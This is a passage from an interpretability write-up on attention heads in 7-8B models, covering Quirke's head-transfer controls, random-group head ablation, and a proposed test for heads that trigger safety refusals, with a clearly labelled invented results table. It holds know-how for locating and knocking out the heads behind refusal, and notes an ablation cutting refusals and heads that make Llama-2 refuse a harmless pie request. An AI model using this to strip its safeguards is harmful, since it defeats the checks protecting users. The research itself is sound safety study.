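| Mistral, dates | 25-12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
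| Mistral, comparison | 8-1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Control moved about as much |

Quirke also used a same-answer control, in which the source and target have the same right answer but ask for different operations. Copying the outputs of Mistral's five comparison heads from a source with the opposite operation reduced how often the right answer ranked first, from 73.0 to 64.5 per cent of questions. Copying them from a same-answer source reduced it from 72.5 to 60.0 per cent, so the copying disrupted the model even when the source's answer was also correct for the target.

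### What a failed transfer can mean

A transfer test could fail because it is too weak to detect a real effect. To check this, Quirke added a function vector to Qwen prompts that left the task unclear, and success on a comparison task rose from 26.7 to 80.0 per cent. But the same vector never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, and the head transfers were meant to override an explicit request.

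A second check used a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact representation of the operation, and changing it made the model give the other operation's answer 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest random control. The other two runs developed no strong representation, so they were no test of the method. Quirke has no example of a head in a full-sized model that overrides an explicit request.

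This gap matters most for the heads whose transfer had no effect, since they may carry an operation that the method can't transfer. It matters less for the clock-time head, because its transfer had a large effect and the control showed that the effect wasn't specific to addition.

Quirke lists other limits. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the questions follow fixed templates, and the main tests cover only attention heads. Feed-forward layers or larger groups of heads might carry an operation that transfers between prompts.

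### Finding heads by removing random groups

Quirke's method of removing heads follows Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, who also developed a faster way to search. Testing all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024 evaluations. Bair and colleagues instead remove random groups of heads, record the model's accuracy each time, and work out by regression which heads account for the losses. If $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 when that run removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise, they choose $\beta_0$ and the head effects $x$ to minimise

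$$\frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1 ,$$

where $M$ is the number of runs. The last term pushes most effects to zero. This suits a task that depends on a few heads, provided the effects of removing several heads roughly add up.

With 100 runs, this method found five heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems by 48.4 points and average accuracy on four general tests by 1.1 points. Testing every head separately found five whose removal lowered GSM8K accuracy by 47.9 points. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. The lists of heads are less reliable than the size of the effect. On average, only a third of the top five heads from 100 runs matched the top five from testing heads separately, probably because two heads cause most of the drop and the rest of the ranking is mostly noise.

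The groups must be small so that few of them include a "universal head". Bair and colleagues found a few of these heads in the first two layers, and removing them damages many tasks. Removing one of them, head 29 in layer 1, lowers GSM8K accuracy from 78.5 to about 1 per cent. We can learn almost nothing about the maths heads in the same group from a run that removes it, because accuracy can hardly fall further. Llama-3.1-8B has three universal heads, so the chance of including at least one is 9 per cent for a group of 32 heads and 2 per cent for a group of 8.

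Quirke first used 256 groups of 32 heads, then switched to 1,024 groups of 8 to reduce this kind of general damage. Both designs remove each head in a 1,024-head model about eight times, but the second removes only seven other heads along with it, instead of 31, and needs four times as many runs. Smaller groups make it easier to attribute damage to the right head, but they don't show whether that head is general-purpose.

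Bair and colleagues list the clock-time head among the five most important for GSM8K in Qwen2.5-7B. All six first-layer heads on their lists for this model, which cover maths, code and rhyming, also appear on Quirke's lists for times, comparison or factual questions. Quirke's lists include 12 of the 28 heads in that layer, so six heads picked at random from it would all be on those lists about once in 400 draws. Some of the overlap comes from combinations that failed Quirke's selectivity test or had broad side effects. Still, the overlap suggests that first-layer heads in Qwen that look specific to one task often matter for several.

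For one task, which is close to toxicity, Bair and colleagues gave models 12 prompts such as "What are five of the most popular swear words or phrases?" and counted the swear words in the answers. Removing one head from Llama-3.1-8B (layer 11, head 2) cut the count by 82 per cent and hardly affected the general tests. But the count would also fall if the model began to refuse or replaced letters with asterisks, so this "swearing head" might normally keep the model from refusing.

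### A proposed transfer test for refusal heads

Frank ran the closest existing test on refusal, swapping one head's output between sensitive prompts and matched controls. Frank treated a head as a candidate trigger for refusal if inserting its output from the control prompt made the control's answer more likely on the sensitive prompt, and the reverse swap made that answer less likely on the control prompt. In Phi-4-mini, each swap for the best candidate moved the model about 3 per cent of the way between the two prompts.

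The clock-time head shows much the same pattern. Copying its output made the source's answer more likely and the target's right answer about 0.28 nats less likely, although the head carried only general context. In Frank's tests, knocking out Qwen3-8B's trigger head affected later heads more than knocking out random heads did. But Frank doesn't appear to have tried a swap from a second harmless prompt, which would show how much any change of context matters. With only Phi's candidate head removed, 32 of 33 sampled answers were still refusals, compared with 8 of 33 when ten heads across several layers were removed.

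The test proposed below hasn't been run. It adapts Quirke's controls to refusal and uses the matched prompts that Son and colleagues wrote to compare safety refusals with knowledge refusals. Two of the models they checked these prompts on, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are also in Quirke's study.

The target is a harmless request that the model answers, such as one for the building management's number. The experimenter copies the candidate head's output into it from four sources, one at a time:

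- a matched harmful request that the model refuses;
- a different harmless request, as the same-computation control;
- a request that the model refuses because it doesn't know the answer, as the same-answer control;
- a random vector that changes the head's output by the same amount.

The same-answer control differs slightly from Quirke's because it matches the harmful source's answer rather than the target's. Some harmless sources should also contain alarming words, as in "Who invented the atomic bomb?", to detect heads that carry only vocabulary. Copying at the template tokens after the request would avoid problems with prompts of different lengths, but would miss heads that act only on earlier tokens.

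The experimenter would then let the model write full answers and count the coherent refusals, $R$, from each source. The effect specific to safety is

$$E_{\text{safety}} = R_{\text{harmful}} - \max\left(R_{\text{harmless}},\; R_{\text{unknown}},\; R_{\text{random}}\right).$$

These invented results show how to read the test, with refusals out of 100 harmless targets:

| Harmful source | Harmless source | Unknown-answer source | Random vector | $E_{\text{safety}}$ | Interpretation |
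|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 52 | The head carries something specific to safety refusals |
| 60 | 4 | 57 | 3 | 3 | The head carries a general signal to refuse |
| 60 | 56 | 58 | 5 | 2 | The head carries general context |
| 60 | 57 | 59 | 55 | 1 | Any change of this size disrupts the model |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | No transfer |

Only the first result would support calling the candidate a safety head. The next three would count against calling it that, although a head that carries a general signal to refuse would still be part of how the model refuses.

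Models often answer questions whose answers are unknown, so the control should use only those that the model actually refuses, as Son and colleagues did. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that, across 11 models, the direction that marks a question as impossible to answer is almost unrelated to the safety-refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.09.

Counting refusals may also hide differences between them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along distinct refusal directions produced the same refusal rate but different styles of refusal. The experimenter should therefore record the reason the model gives. If the model cited privacy when the source was harmful, but said it had no information when the source was an unknown-answer prompt, the head would carry something about the reason as well as the decision, even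 if the two refusal rates were equal.

If no source produced refusals, the result would be inconclusive unless the same procedure worked on heads already known to cause refusal. The six heads that made Llama-2 refuse to explain how to make a pie would be a suitable positive control, at least in that model. Even a convincing failure to transfer wouldn't show that the model can refuse without the candidate. For example, Qwen needs the clock-time head to answer questions about time, even though it doesn't carry the operation from one prompt to another.
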